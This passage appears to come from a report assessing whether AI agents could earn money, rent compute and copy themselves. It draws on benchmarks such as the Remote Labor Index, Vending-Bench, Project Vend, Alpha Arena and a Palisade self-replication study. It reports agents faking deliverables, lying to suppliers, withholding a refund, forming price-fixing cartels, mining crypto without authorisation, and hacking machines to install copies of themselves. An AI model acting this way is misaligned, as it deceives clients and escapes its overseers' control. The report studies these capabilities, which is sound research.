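The better set-up can't explain all of the rise in scores. According to Brand and Burnham, the testers had already installed more software and lengthened the time limit when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4%. In July, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all worked under the new conditions, apart from Fable 5's higher cap, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. The effects of the model and the set-up can't be separated in the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.6 had worked in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, without the new critic. The July update doesn't include a run of Opus 4.6 in the new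 set-up, which would have made that comparison possible.

Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are easier to compare, because Anthropic put both in one table. If it ran them under the same conditions, nearly all of the gain came from the model. Fable 5.2 also costs a fifth less per token, so a fixed budget buys a quarter more tokens. The table doesn't include the scaffold or the spending cap, so readers can't tell from it what a 41.3% success rate costs.

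### An apartment that no client would accept

One of the ten projects the team has made public shows how agents fail now. A client wants their apartment's bathroom redesigned and provides a scanned floor plan from the land registry, some photos and a set of measurements. The client asks for three bathroom designs, each with several realistic images and the 3D model behind them; six furniture layouts for the apartment; a clean technical drawing traced from the scan; and plans for the lighting, floors and electrical outlets. The professional reported 22 hours of work.

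GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom and a 3D model that was an untextured, badly formed lump. When the Center for AI Safety opened the 3D file, it found that the agent had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model.

For this client, a fake image is worse than an ugly but honest one. The images should show a room that can be built, with walls and fittings that match the measurements, and a generated picture may show a bath that doesn't fit. The client had also asked for the 3D file, so anyone who opened it would have discovered the fraud. On a freelance platform, that would have damaged the agent's reputation.

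Fable 5 did better on the same project, with more accurate plans and a more detailed model. But the Center for AI Safety writes that a client would have accepted none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it showcased. Another of the three was a 3D model of an engagement ring, which looked good at first, but a jeweller would have noticed the careless work on the prongs that hold the stone. A year earlier, many failures were as crude as an empty file or a child-like drawing. Faults like the ring's take expertise to spot, so they are harder for an agent to find in its own work.

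### Why an automated judge overrated the new models

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with a frontier agent. This judge opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated the judge on four older agents: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human judges had passed 3.3% of these agents' work overall, and the researchers set the judge's pass threshold to produce about the same rate.

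The automated grader then judged work from models it had not seen. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the 6.25% that people had passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the 8.33% that people had passed. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the difficulty of judging the work. Judging a 3D project properly requires opening it in the right program, turning the model around and looking at the geometry. A judge that looks only at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture will pass it. Agents are still weak at operating professional software, so an agent acting as judge shares the weakness of the agent that did the work.

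The calibration probably made the problem worse, because the researchers fitted the threshold to work that nearly always failed, often for obvious reasons. Such a threshold can catch empty files and eight-second videos but still be bad at telling a polished failure from a success, and the newer models produce many more polished failures.

This is a reason to distrust an AI judge's pass rates for models newer than those its makers used to calibrate it. It also matters for an agent working alone, which has to decide when a job is ready to send to the client. The critic in the July set-up improved the work, but it is an AI judge too, and most of the projects it reviewed still failed.

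### Long jobs were no harder than short ones

On software tasks, models are generally less likely to finish a job the longer it takes a skilled person. Testers therefore summarize a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete reliably. If freelance work followed the same rule, an agent could take only jobs below a certain length.

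When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by the hours the professional had reported, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the jobs got longer. Success depended on the kind of work. Models failed at transcribing music and play-testing a real-time game, which are quick for a person with the right skills, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

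This finding is tentative. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had only 15 and 20 successes across all the groups, the hours are the freelancers' own estimates, and about a fifth of the projects could have moved the line considerably. Even so, a steep fall like the one in software would probably have been visible. An agent would do better to choose jobs by field than by size, and a big job in a good field may be worth more to it than a small one.

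### Software and office work

Agents do much better outside the multimedia work that dominates the Remote Labor Index. The earliest test against freelance prices was *SWE-Lancer*, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published in February 2025. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. In some tasks the model had to fix a bug or add a feature, and automated tests checked whether the software then worked as a user would expect. In others it had to choose between several proposals for a job, and the testers compared its choice with the hiring manager's. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have earned about $400,000.

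*SWE-Lancer* is now mostly of historical interest because its scores describe models from early 2025, and coding agents have improved enormously since. Its dollar total was also easy to misread, since it added up what clients had paid people and didn't account for the cost of running the model or whether anybody would have hired it. Mazeika and colleagues classed it as a benchmark of one specialised skill and built their own partly to go beyond such benchmarks.

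GDPval, also from OpenAI, covers office work. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. According to Brand and Burnham, teams of experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote in Excel that follows certain international standards. Expert judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie, so the AI's share of wins and ties measures roughly the same thing as the automation rate.

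By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 71% at its top effort setting, but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The difference in effort can account for only a small part of the gap. GDPval's jobs are shorter and mostly involve research and writing, and its files are mostly Office documents. The same model could be competent at office work and very poor at animation.

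GDPval also has weaknesses. More than half of its tasks depend on searching the live web, where pages disappear. About 5% treat a period that has already passed as if it were in the future, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham also couldn't tell what the testers had done to make the judges think like paying customers and not be swayed by appearances. GDPval's top score was already 74% in February, which left less room for improvement than any other benchmark they reviewed, so it is of little use for measuring how much better the newest models are.

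A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, leaves more room for improvement and has a newer score. The company Mercor built it from tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and an AI model checks the answers against a list of facts. That is a safer use of an AI judge than deciding whether a ring looks professional. The top score was 30% in February. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, but Mercor released a new version of the tasks between the two scores, which may explain part of the rise. Opus 5.5 is just behind with 73.5%, or about three in four of these office tasks, while it completes about one in five of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

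The higher number is more relevant for an agent that does only a narrow range of work. But clients can often get the same office work directly from a model, so the jobs agents do best may pay the least.

### Are the tasks too self-contained?

Brand and Burnham object that the tasks behind all of these scores are clear and complete in a way that real work seldom is. The agent gets one fixed set of instructions and returns one set of files. It can't ask what the client meant, show a draft or get feedback. On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index it also gets all the information it needs and little else, while an office worker would have to find the right file among hundreds and remember what the boss said last week. They conclude that even very high scores would mean people do such jobs differently, with more delegating and checking, but wouldn't show that AI could do the jobs from beginning to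 end.

The missing office context matters least for an agent that freelances. Brand and Burnham themselves say that the clean set-up of the Remote Labor Index is more realistic for freelance work, where an outside worker knows little about the client's business. The top score on APEX-Agents, the test that deliberately hides useful files among irrelevant ones, has more than doubled since February.

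A stronger objection is that the Remote Labor Index leaves out conversation with the client. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want until they see something they don't like. The benchmark removes more of this difficulty than it may seem to, because the brief and input files come from the professional who did the job, and who by then knew which questions had come up and how the client had answered them. Mazeika and colleagues tried to keep the wording close to the client's original request, but they also made sure that every brief was sufficient by itself. An agent working from a client's first message would often have less information.

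Conversation can also help the agent, since a client who says what is wrong has done part of the checking. *UpBench* (2025), from Upwork's own researchers, tested something like this on some 300 small, well-defined jobs from the platform. Expert freelancers wrote the criteria and graded the work of that year's models. When an agent failed, an expert told it what was missing and let it try again, and some of the failed jobs then succeeded. Feedback from a client is an ordinary part of freelancing, so a test without it underrates the agent, but feedback from an expert hired to look after the agent counts as human help. The feedback in *UpBench* came from experts, who are usually better than clients at saying what is wrong, so the results with feedback probably overstate somewhat how well the agents would do with feedback from clients.

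AI agents score lower on tests with messier work than on GDPval. On tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, the leading models averaged 65% of the marks in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026), and none of six newer or comparable models met the standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of long professional tasks, the best agent passes 45.9%.

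### The grade: partly solved

As of December 2026, AI agents can partly do the work on a commission to an acceptable standard, provided someone else has won and specified it. A year earlier, this capability was clearly a bottleneck on the mix of jobs in the Remote Labor Index. Even in July 2026, the best agent failed more than four in five projects.

Paid work isn't largely solved, because the best agent completes only 41.3% of projects on that index, and its scores on office work come from tests with unusually clear instructions. Paid work would be a bottleneck if agents had to accept every job, but they can specialise, and the leading models complete about three in four office tasks without human help.

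Specialising only works if the agent knows what it is good at. It can't predict this from the size of a job, because success depends on the kind of work and hardly at all on its length. The automated judge's mistakes suggest that the agent can't yet rely on its own opinion of the result either. At Fable 5.2's success rate, an agent that took every job on the Remote Labor Index would send 141 of 240 clients work they could reasonably refuse to pay for.

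## Turning good work into net income

An agent that attempted all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index at Fable 5.2's automation rate would be paid for 99 of them but would have to cover the running costs of all 240. Whether it made a profit would depend on the value of the accepted projects and the average cost of an attempt, neither of which the automation rate measures.

### What one attempt is worth

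The professionals' prices for the 240 projects total $143,991, an average of about $600. Suppose the agent wins every job it wants, is as likely to succeed on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, and pays no marketplace commission. Suppose also that clients pay the full price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest. The agent's expected revenue per attempt is then $600 times its success rate, or $95 for Fable 5 (15.8%) and $248 for Fable 5.2 (41.3%).

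The closest figures to published costs are the spending caps from July 2026. If the models had spent their full caps on every attempt, Fable 5, capped at $150 per project, would have lost $55 per attempt and spent about $950 for each project that a client would accept. Opus 4.8, capped at $50, would have almost exactly broken even, because 8.3% of $600 is about $50. GPT-5.5 would have lost about $12 per attempt.

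These are worst cases, because the Center for AI Safety chose the caps so that few projects would reach them. In the 2025 tests, the agents used less than a tenth of their budgets on average. Fable 5 would have made a profit if its average bill was under $95, which is quite possible. The center hasn't published that average and has left a proper study of how spending affects results for later.

If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 cap in November, it would net at least $98 per attempt, making it the first model on the index that could hit that cap on every project and still make money. But the November cap is unpublished and may have been much higher, and the model would lose money if its costs exceeded $248 per attempt.

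### Cheap jobs and one very expensive one

The $600 average probably makes the agents look better than they are. A single $22,500 project makes up 16% of the total value, and without it the average falls to $508. The median price is only $200.

In 2025 the agents also succeeded mainly on cheap projects. Mazeika and colleagues published the dollar value of what each agent completed. Across the six agents in their main results, the 25 successes were worth $5,768 in all, an average of $231. (Some of these successes were probably on the same projects.) The next table shows expected revenue per attempt if accepted projects are worth less than the average. Each figure is also the most an agent could spend per attempt without losing money.

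| Value of an accepted project | Opus 4.8 (8.3%) | Fable 5 (15.8%) | Fable 5.2 (41.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600, the mean price | $50 | $95 | $248 |
| $231, the average success in 2025 | $19 | $36 | $95 |
| $200, the median price | $17 | $32 | $83 |

At the median price, even Fable 5.2 would lose $67 per attempt if it spent $150 on each. The true figure for the newest models is probably between the first two rows. In July, success rates were flat or slightly rising as projects got longer, and longer projects tend to pay more, so the bias towards low-paying work may have shrunk. Dollar values for the July models would have settled this, but the Center for AI Safety didn't publish them.

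Mazeika and colleagues proposed two monetary measures, but neither gives an agent's profit. "Dollars earned" adds up the prices of the projects an agent completes and ignores what the agent cost to run. "Autoflation" includes that cost. It is the percentage by which the total price of all the projects falls if each one goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can do it acceptably. But when an AI attempt fails, the calculation uses the human's price and leaves out the money spent on the attempt. It also picks the cheapest successful agent for each project after the results are known. That is useful to an economist estimating how far prices could fall, but an agent living off its earnings can't swap itself for a better model after seeing the result.

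### Picking jobs, and paying to get them

An agent does better if it is selective about which jobs it attempts. On a job that pays $v$ and costs $c$ to attempt, the agent breaks even when its chance of success is $c/v$. An attempt costing $50 on a $200 job needs a 25% chance, and an attempt costing $150 needs 75%. If Fable 5.2 could recognise half of its failures in advance and turn those projects down, it would succeed on about 58% of the rest, and its average revenue per attempt at a $200 job would rise from $83 to $116.

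The leading models complete about three in four office tasks, so a $200 office job would be worth about $150 per attempt. The difficulty is finding a client who will still pay $200 for it.

Commission and the search for work pull the other way. With both included, the expected profit per attempt is

$$p\,v\,(1-f) - c - \frac{b}{w},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the client accepts the work, $f$ is the marketplace's commission, $b$ is the cost of making one bid and $w$ is the chance that a bid wins the job. The last term is there because an agent that wins one bid in twenty has to make twenty bids for each job.

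According to SQ Magazine's *Upwork Statistics 2026* (2026), Upwork kept 19% of what clients spent in 2025. That includes fees charged to clients, so freelancers lose less than 19%. If an agent lost the full 19%, paid $1 per bid and won one job for every twenty bids, Fable 5.2's $83 on $200 jobs would fall to $47, which would have to cover its model, critic and server. On $600 jobs, it would have $181 for those costs.

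The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, and it may be optimistic for an agent with no work history. None of the benchmarks test whether a client would hire the agent. They also assume that it already has an account for receiving payments from clients, and getting one is a separate problem.

### What clients now pay for

The prices on the Remote Labor Index are also historical. Most of the projects with known dates come from the five years before the benchmark's release, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that inflation would make the same work more expensive today. But AI has since pushed prices down, most of all for the jobs that agents do best.

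Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese account of the freelance market, reports that on an earnings call about the first quarter of 2026, Upwork's managers described AI as hitting contracts of $500 or less. The median project on the Remote Labor Index is well below $500. Vollna, a firm that tracks Upwork postings, counted more than 2.2 million in 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. These are the small, well-defined jobs that an agent without a reputation would start with. Many clients have presumably stopped posting them because they can ask a chatbot instead.

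For the jobs that remain, price matters more and the seller's record matters less. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports their finding that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. In that work, a freelancer's profile, including education, job history and client ratings, became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful.

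This helps a newcomer that can charge less than people, but it helps less once many agents can do the same. A good record also keeps most of its value after a 7.8% fall, so a seller with no ratings is still at a disadvantage.

Clients are meanwhile asking for more work that involves AI. OpenAI studied this demand with Upwork, and its *Work at the Frontier* (10 November 2026) describes new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same kind of work and the same month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but clients paid for about 41% more hours over the first 90 days on hourly contracts.

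So the budgets are bigger mostly because the jobs are bigger. A person has to work more hours to earn the extra money, but that might suit an agent, whose hours cost little. However, a client who wants an AI tool built may also want it connected to the company's own systems, tested and documented, which takes passwords and conversations that the freelance benchmarks leave out. According to Huxiu, almost half of the AI-related IT and networking projects on Upwork ask for expert-level experience. The study's figures, which run to April 2026, are also only associations, so they can't show that adding AI to a job raises its price.

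AI work can pay more than other work and still be getting cheaper, as one would expect when many new sellers enter the market. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average revenue per contract fell by 13%. That fall is compatible with the bigger budgets because the 52% compares AI-related jobs with other jobs posted in the same month, while the 13% compares one category with itself a year earlier.

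### Running a shop in a simulation

An agent that sells goods doesn't risk a client refusing its work, but it has to buy well, set prices and keep cash in hand. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built Vending-Bench to measure how well agents do this.

In the current version of Vending-Bench, the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It finds suppliers by searching the internet, negotiates with them by email, and moves stock from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists complications added in the second version, such as late deliveries and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. The score is the average final bank balance across five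 runs.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both from early 2026, scored more than $7,000. That is a gain of about $6,500 on the starting money, or $18 a day. The summary compares this with a "human baseline" of $63,000 and attributes the gap to poor negotiation, careless choice of suppliers and failure to stick to strategies. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the baseline is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good player could make, and nobody played the game to produce it. Still, the estimate is nine times the models' score, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

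A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $1,500 to $2,500 at Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million. Unless the simulated accounts already charge for tokens, a real agent would have to pay for this output, and for rereading its own history at every step, out of its $6,500. It would still come out ahead, but by much less than the score implies.

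More capable models haven't always earned more. Fable 5 had the highest score on the Remote Labor Index in July, but Distill Intelligence, a site that follows news about AI companies, reports that it underperformed on Vending-Bench. Anthropic (2026) corrected the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release, to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort rather than at the maximum, so thinking beyond that level didn't earn it more. Running a business takes different abilities from completing a commission, and an agent that sells its own work needs at least some of both.

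Part of the simulated income also comes from misconduct that would bring penalties outside a simulation. In its runs, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, lied to suppliers in negotiations, and arranged with rival agents to keep prices up. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, better behaviour in Opus 4.8, and worse behaviour again in Fable 5, which tended to justify its actions. Distill Intelligence adds that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. Nobody in the simulation sues, complains to the card company or reports the shop to a regulator. In a real market, an agent that depends on one marketplace account could lose all of its income over one unpaid refund, so these scores overstate what the same behaviour would earn over time.

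### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a checkout tablet, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and played the part of the wholesalers.

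The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs about $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave a staff discount even though almost all its customers were staff, and it told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Most of these mistakes came from trying to please people or failing to check a number, rather than from being unable to do the work.

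In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better software. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and had to look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. Another agent acted as chief executive. Weeks with a negative margin almost disappeared, and Anthropic gave more credit to the checking procedures than to the chief executive, which approved most requests for leniency. This is encouraging for self-sustaining agents because a scaffold can enforce such procedures without a person.

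But the shop was still sheltered. Anthropic supplied the premises, the customers and the model, and people handled the goods. When the Wall Street Journal put a version of the shopkeeper in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving stock away, and it ended up losing more than $1,000. An agent selling to strangers would also face customers who try to talk it into giveaways, some of them for profit.

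Andon Labs has since given agents whole shops to run. Its agent Luna runs a store that employs people, and another, Mona, has taken 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, a little under $5,000, according to Distill Intelligence. Mona has also closed business deals, hosted events for AI agents and accepted promotional offers, and lost money on one event for the sake of publicity. The sales figure doesn't account for rent, wages and stock, and a small shop's rent alone could exceed $5,000. Andon Labs also paid to set the businesses up. These experiments are the best evidence that agents can run a shop day to day, but much weaker evidence that a shop can earn enough to cover the cost of the agent.

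### Trading with real money

Agents have so far had poor results in financial trading, which Qu and colleagues list among the ways an agent could fund itself. Trading seems well suited to agents because they don't have to win clients, deliver files or stock shelves.

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, which the research firm Nof1 ran for about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025. Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each, along with the same market data and instructions, and let them trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human advice. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost between 31% and 63%. The combined value of the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $43,000.

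One short run in a volatile market isn't enough to rank the models. Qwen's gain could easily be luck, since the agents traded with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. The losses are a little more informative because four of the six models lost money, but price movements in those few weeks could also explain much of them. All six models are now more than a year old. To show real trading skill, a test would need to last many months, run each model several times and compare the results with holding the same assets.

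An agent that could trade profitably would still need capital. Even with the dollar-an-hour model that Qu and colleagues mention, a $10,000 account would have to earn 1.7% a week after trading fees, or 87% of the account over a year, just to cover the running costs. Very few human investors manage such returns for long. With $1 million the agent would need under 1% a year, but it could then pay its running costs for decades without earning anything.

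### Illicit income

The 2023 definition of autonomous replication counts cybercrime as a way to make money, so a complete account has to include unauthorised income. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes the clearest reported case. An Alibaba-affiliated team found that ROME, an agent it was training, had attempted to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation or any prompt asking for it. The attempt set off internal security alarms, and the researchers tightened the restrictions on the agent and changed its training. Axios gives no figure for any income. Mining on someone else's computers leaves the owner with the bill, so success would have shown that the agent could take resources from its sponsor, not that it could operate without one. Income of this kind also lasts only until somebody notices.

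### Why earning gets a lower grade than the work

Doing the work is rated "partly solved", but net earning is a bottleneck as of December 2026, because the agents in these tests either lost money or relied on people for parts of the business they were supposed to be running. Project Vend came closest to a steady profit, but its customers were Anthropic's staff and people handled the stock. In Alpha Arena the agents worked alone, and four of the six lost heavily. The good Vending-Bench scores come from a simulation and include some money that a real shop would have had to give back.

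The grade could change quickly. Fable 5.2 already succeeds often enough to make a profit on the average Remote Labor Index project at July's spending limits, provided that clients hire it and still pay close to the old prices. The Upwork figures give reason to doubt that they would pay those prices for small jobs. An agent that spent only a few dollars per attempt could still make a profit at much lower prices. On a $50 job, for example, Fable 5.2's success rate would bring in about $21 per attempt, which would easily cover the costs of an agent that spent as little as those of 2025 but not one that spent $50.

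## Renting and configuring computers to run on

An agent that earns money still has to use it to obtain a machine, set the machine up to run a model and its scaffold, and keep it running. A single score may not show which of these tasks the agent can do. For example, RepliBench's tests of replicating onto compute start with machines the testers supply, so they don't measure whether an agent can obtain one.

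### Obtaining a machine

Once a customer has an account and a way to pay, renting a cloud server takes a few clicks or one command. Cloud companies now also sell to agents directly. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, previewed a service that lets AI assistants operate a customer's account, and listed launching servers among its uses. The full release works with Claude Code and other agents, and AWS (2026) charges only for the resources the agent creates. The agent has whatever permissions the account holder gives it.

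Choosing a sensible machine is harder than starting one. In May 2026 an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network whose members mostly use small, cheap servers. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent rented five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus extra services to guard against failures. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, and each run duplicated the whole installation. The operator found out a day later from a $6,531.30 card charge, which AWS eventually cut to $1,894.

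The agent rented the machines without trouble, but it failed to match them to the job and didn't notice that it was paying for the same thing several times. The bill is embarrassing for a company, but an agent living on its own income would probably have gone bankrupt within hours. One case can't show how common such mistakes are, and a spending limit on the account would have limited the loss.

With an account and money supplied, obtaining a machine is **partly solved** as of December 2026. Agents are probably better at the mechanical steps than this grade suggests. But the 84% on RepliBench comes from simulated providers, and all the server benchmarks discussed below give the agent a machine at the start, so they don't test whether it would rent a suitable one at a price it could afford. The grade also excludes opening the account, which depends on each provider's identity requirements.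 Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP*, writes that Claude Code can now open an AWS account too, but a personal blog post is weak evidence.

### What it costs to run an open-weight model

An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model needs one or more graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the weights. A rough estimate is

$$\text{memory} \approx \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}.$$

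Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 122 billion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 61 GB. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so it won't run well on a 64 GB card, but a 96 GB card leaves 35 GB spare. Storing each parameter in less space makes a model cheaper to run but usually lowers its quality somewhat.

On 14 November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed a typical price of $1.38 an hour for one kind of 96 GB card. A month has about 730 hours, so the rent comes to

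$$\$1.38 \times 730 \approx \$1{,}007.$$

The next table repeats the calculation for the same model with less compression, running on an H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The price is the $2.74 an hour that customers were paying in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Rent per month |
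|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 GB | One 96 GB card | $1,007 |
| 1 | 122 GB | Two H100s | $4,000 |
| 2 | 244 GB | Four H100s | $8,001 |

The middle row matches a real installation. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study for the security lab Palisade Research, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a copy of this model, about 119 GB, on two H100s and estimated the rent at $5 to $8 an hour.

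An agent might well pay more than these figures. The median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, 29% above the transaction price, and a new customer with no contract is more likely to pay the advertised price. Prices also move quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that they were still rising at the end of November, and the typical price of one smaller card on the overfeed.news list had more than doubled in a week.

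#### The same money spent on a hosted model

An hour of GPU time has no standard equivalent in tokens, because the comparison depends on how much work the agent has. One way to compare them is to count tasks. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten hosted models on repairing broken online services and recorded the bill for each attempt. An attempt could last up to an hour and used 4 million tokens on average. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

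| Hosted model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per successful repair | Attempts for $1,007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.81 | 39% | $2.08 | 1,243 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2.00 | 54% | $3.70 | 504 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.28 | 59% | $5.56 | 307 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $1.97 | 31% | $6.35 | 511 |

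A month's rent on the cheapest set-up would buy about 500 attempts with Opus 5.5, or 16 or 17 a day. An agent that does fewer substantial tasks than that would pay less for Opus 5.5 than for its own GPU, and would almost certainly get better work. A busier agent might save money by renting a GPU, if a single card could keep up and the weaker model could do the tasks.

The list price per token is a poor guide to these bills. GLM-5.3 is much cheaper per token than Opus 5.5 but cost about the same per attempt. Four million tokens at GPT-6 Astra's full input price would cost $40, but the average attempt cost $3.28. Much of that difference probably comes from discounts on text the model has already read, since an agent resends its whole history at every step. Anthropic, for example, charges $8 per million tokens of new input to Fable 5.2 but $0.20 for input it has stored from earlier steps.

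Renting a GPU frees the agent from relying on model companies, but the agent pays for the GPU even when it has no work. If it switches the machine off to save money, it also switches itself off, and something else has to start it again.

An agent could cover $1,000 a month with about five accepted jobs at the Remote Labor Index's median price of $200, before commission and other costs. The harder part is winning those jobs with a model that fits on one GPU.

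### Setting the machine up

Configuring a server is mostly command-line work, which agents have become good at. Early command-line tests asked a model to turn one sentence into one command. Newer tests such as *TerminalWorld* (2026), which takes its tasks from recordings of people working in a terminal, require an agent to take many steps and respond to the computer's output. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 52.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

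An agent that is good with commands may still fail to set up a working server, so deployment tests are more informative. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 deployment tasks. The agent gets an application's code and a request written like a customer's, and has up to 35 minutes to write the configuration files. The testers then shut down anything the agent has running, rebuild the system from the agent's files in a clean environment, and check that it starts, stays up, behaves correctly and meets the specification.

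This is close to what an agent needs when it moves to a new host, because a server that depends on a forgotten manual fix would fail the rebuild. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, solved 75.0% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and the weakest solved 52.9%. The most common failure, in 110 of 313 cases, was a system that built without errors but never became stable.

The models' average success rate was 82.0% at repairing a broken configuration and 51.3% at writing a new one. All seven models showed this gap, though some of it may come from differences between the two sets of tasks. A newly rented machine needs a new configuration, which is the harder kind of work, but an agent has to write the files only once and can reuse them on every later machine.

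These scores probably understate what the best agents can do now. Ding and colleagues tested mostly mid-priced models and limited most tasks to 40 tool calls. When they gave the stronger Claude Opus 5 twelve of the tasks without a limit, it solved eleven. A junior engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 of 25 tasks, compared with 18 for the model alone. But the engineer also had a better scaffold, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the person and how much from the software.

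To run a model, an agent also has to get the GPU working, a difficulty that ordinary web services don't have. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) started agents on a fresh cloud machine with no GPU drivers and asked them to get the software from a published research paper running. The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of 51 tasks, including 13 of the 25 tasks from AI research, most of which needed a GPU. Research code is often old and badly documented, so this is a harder test than installing a popular program for serving models.

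Of the 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent stopped on its own, usually after checking something easier than the task required. For example, it might confirm that a program loads without running the experiment. An agent that made this mistake while setting up its own replacement could shut down the old machine before testing the new one properly, and stop running permanently.

### The Palisade self-replication study

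The most direct evidence on whether agents can install a model comes from a May 2026 study by Air and colleagues, in which agents tried to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The table below gives the share of runs that reached each milestone, excluding runs in which the model refused.

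| Model | Full control of the target | Weights copied | Model server started | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

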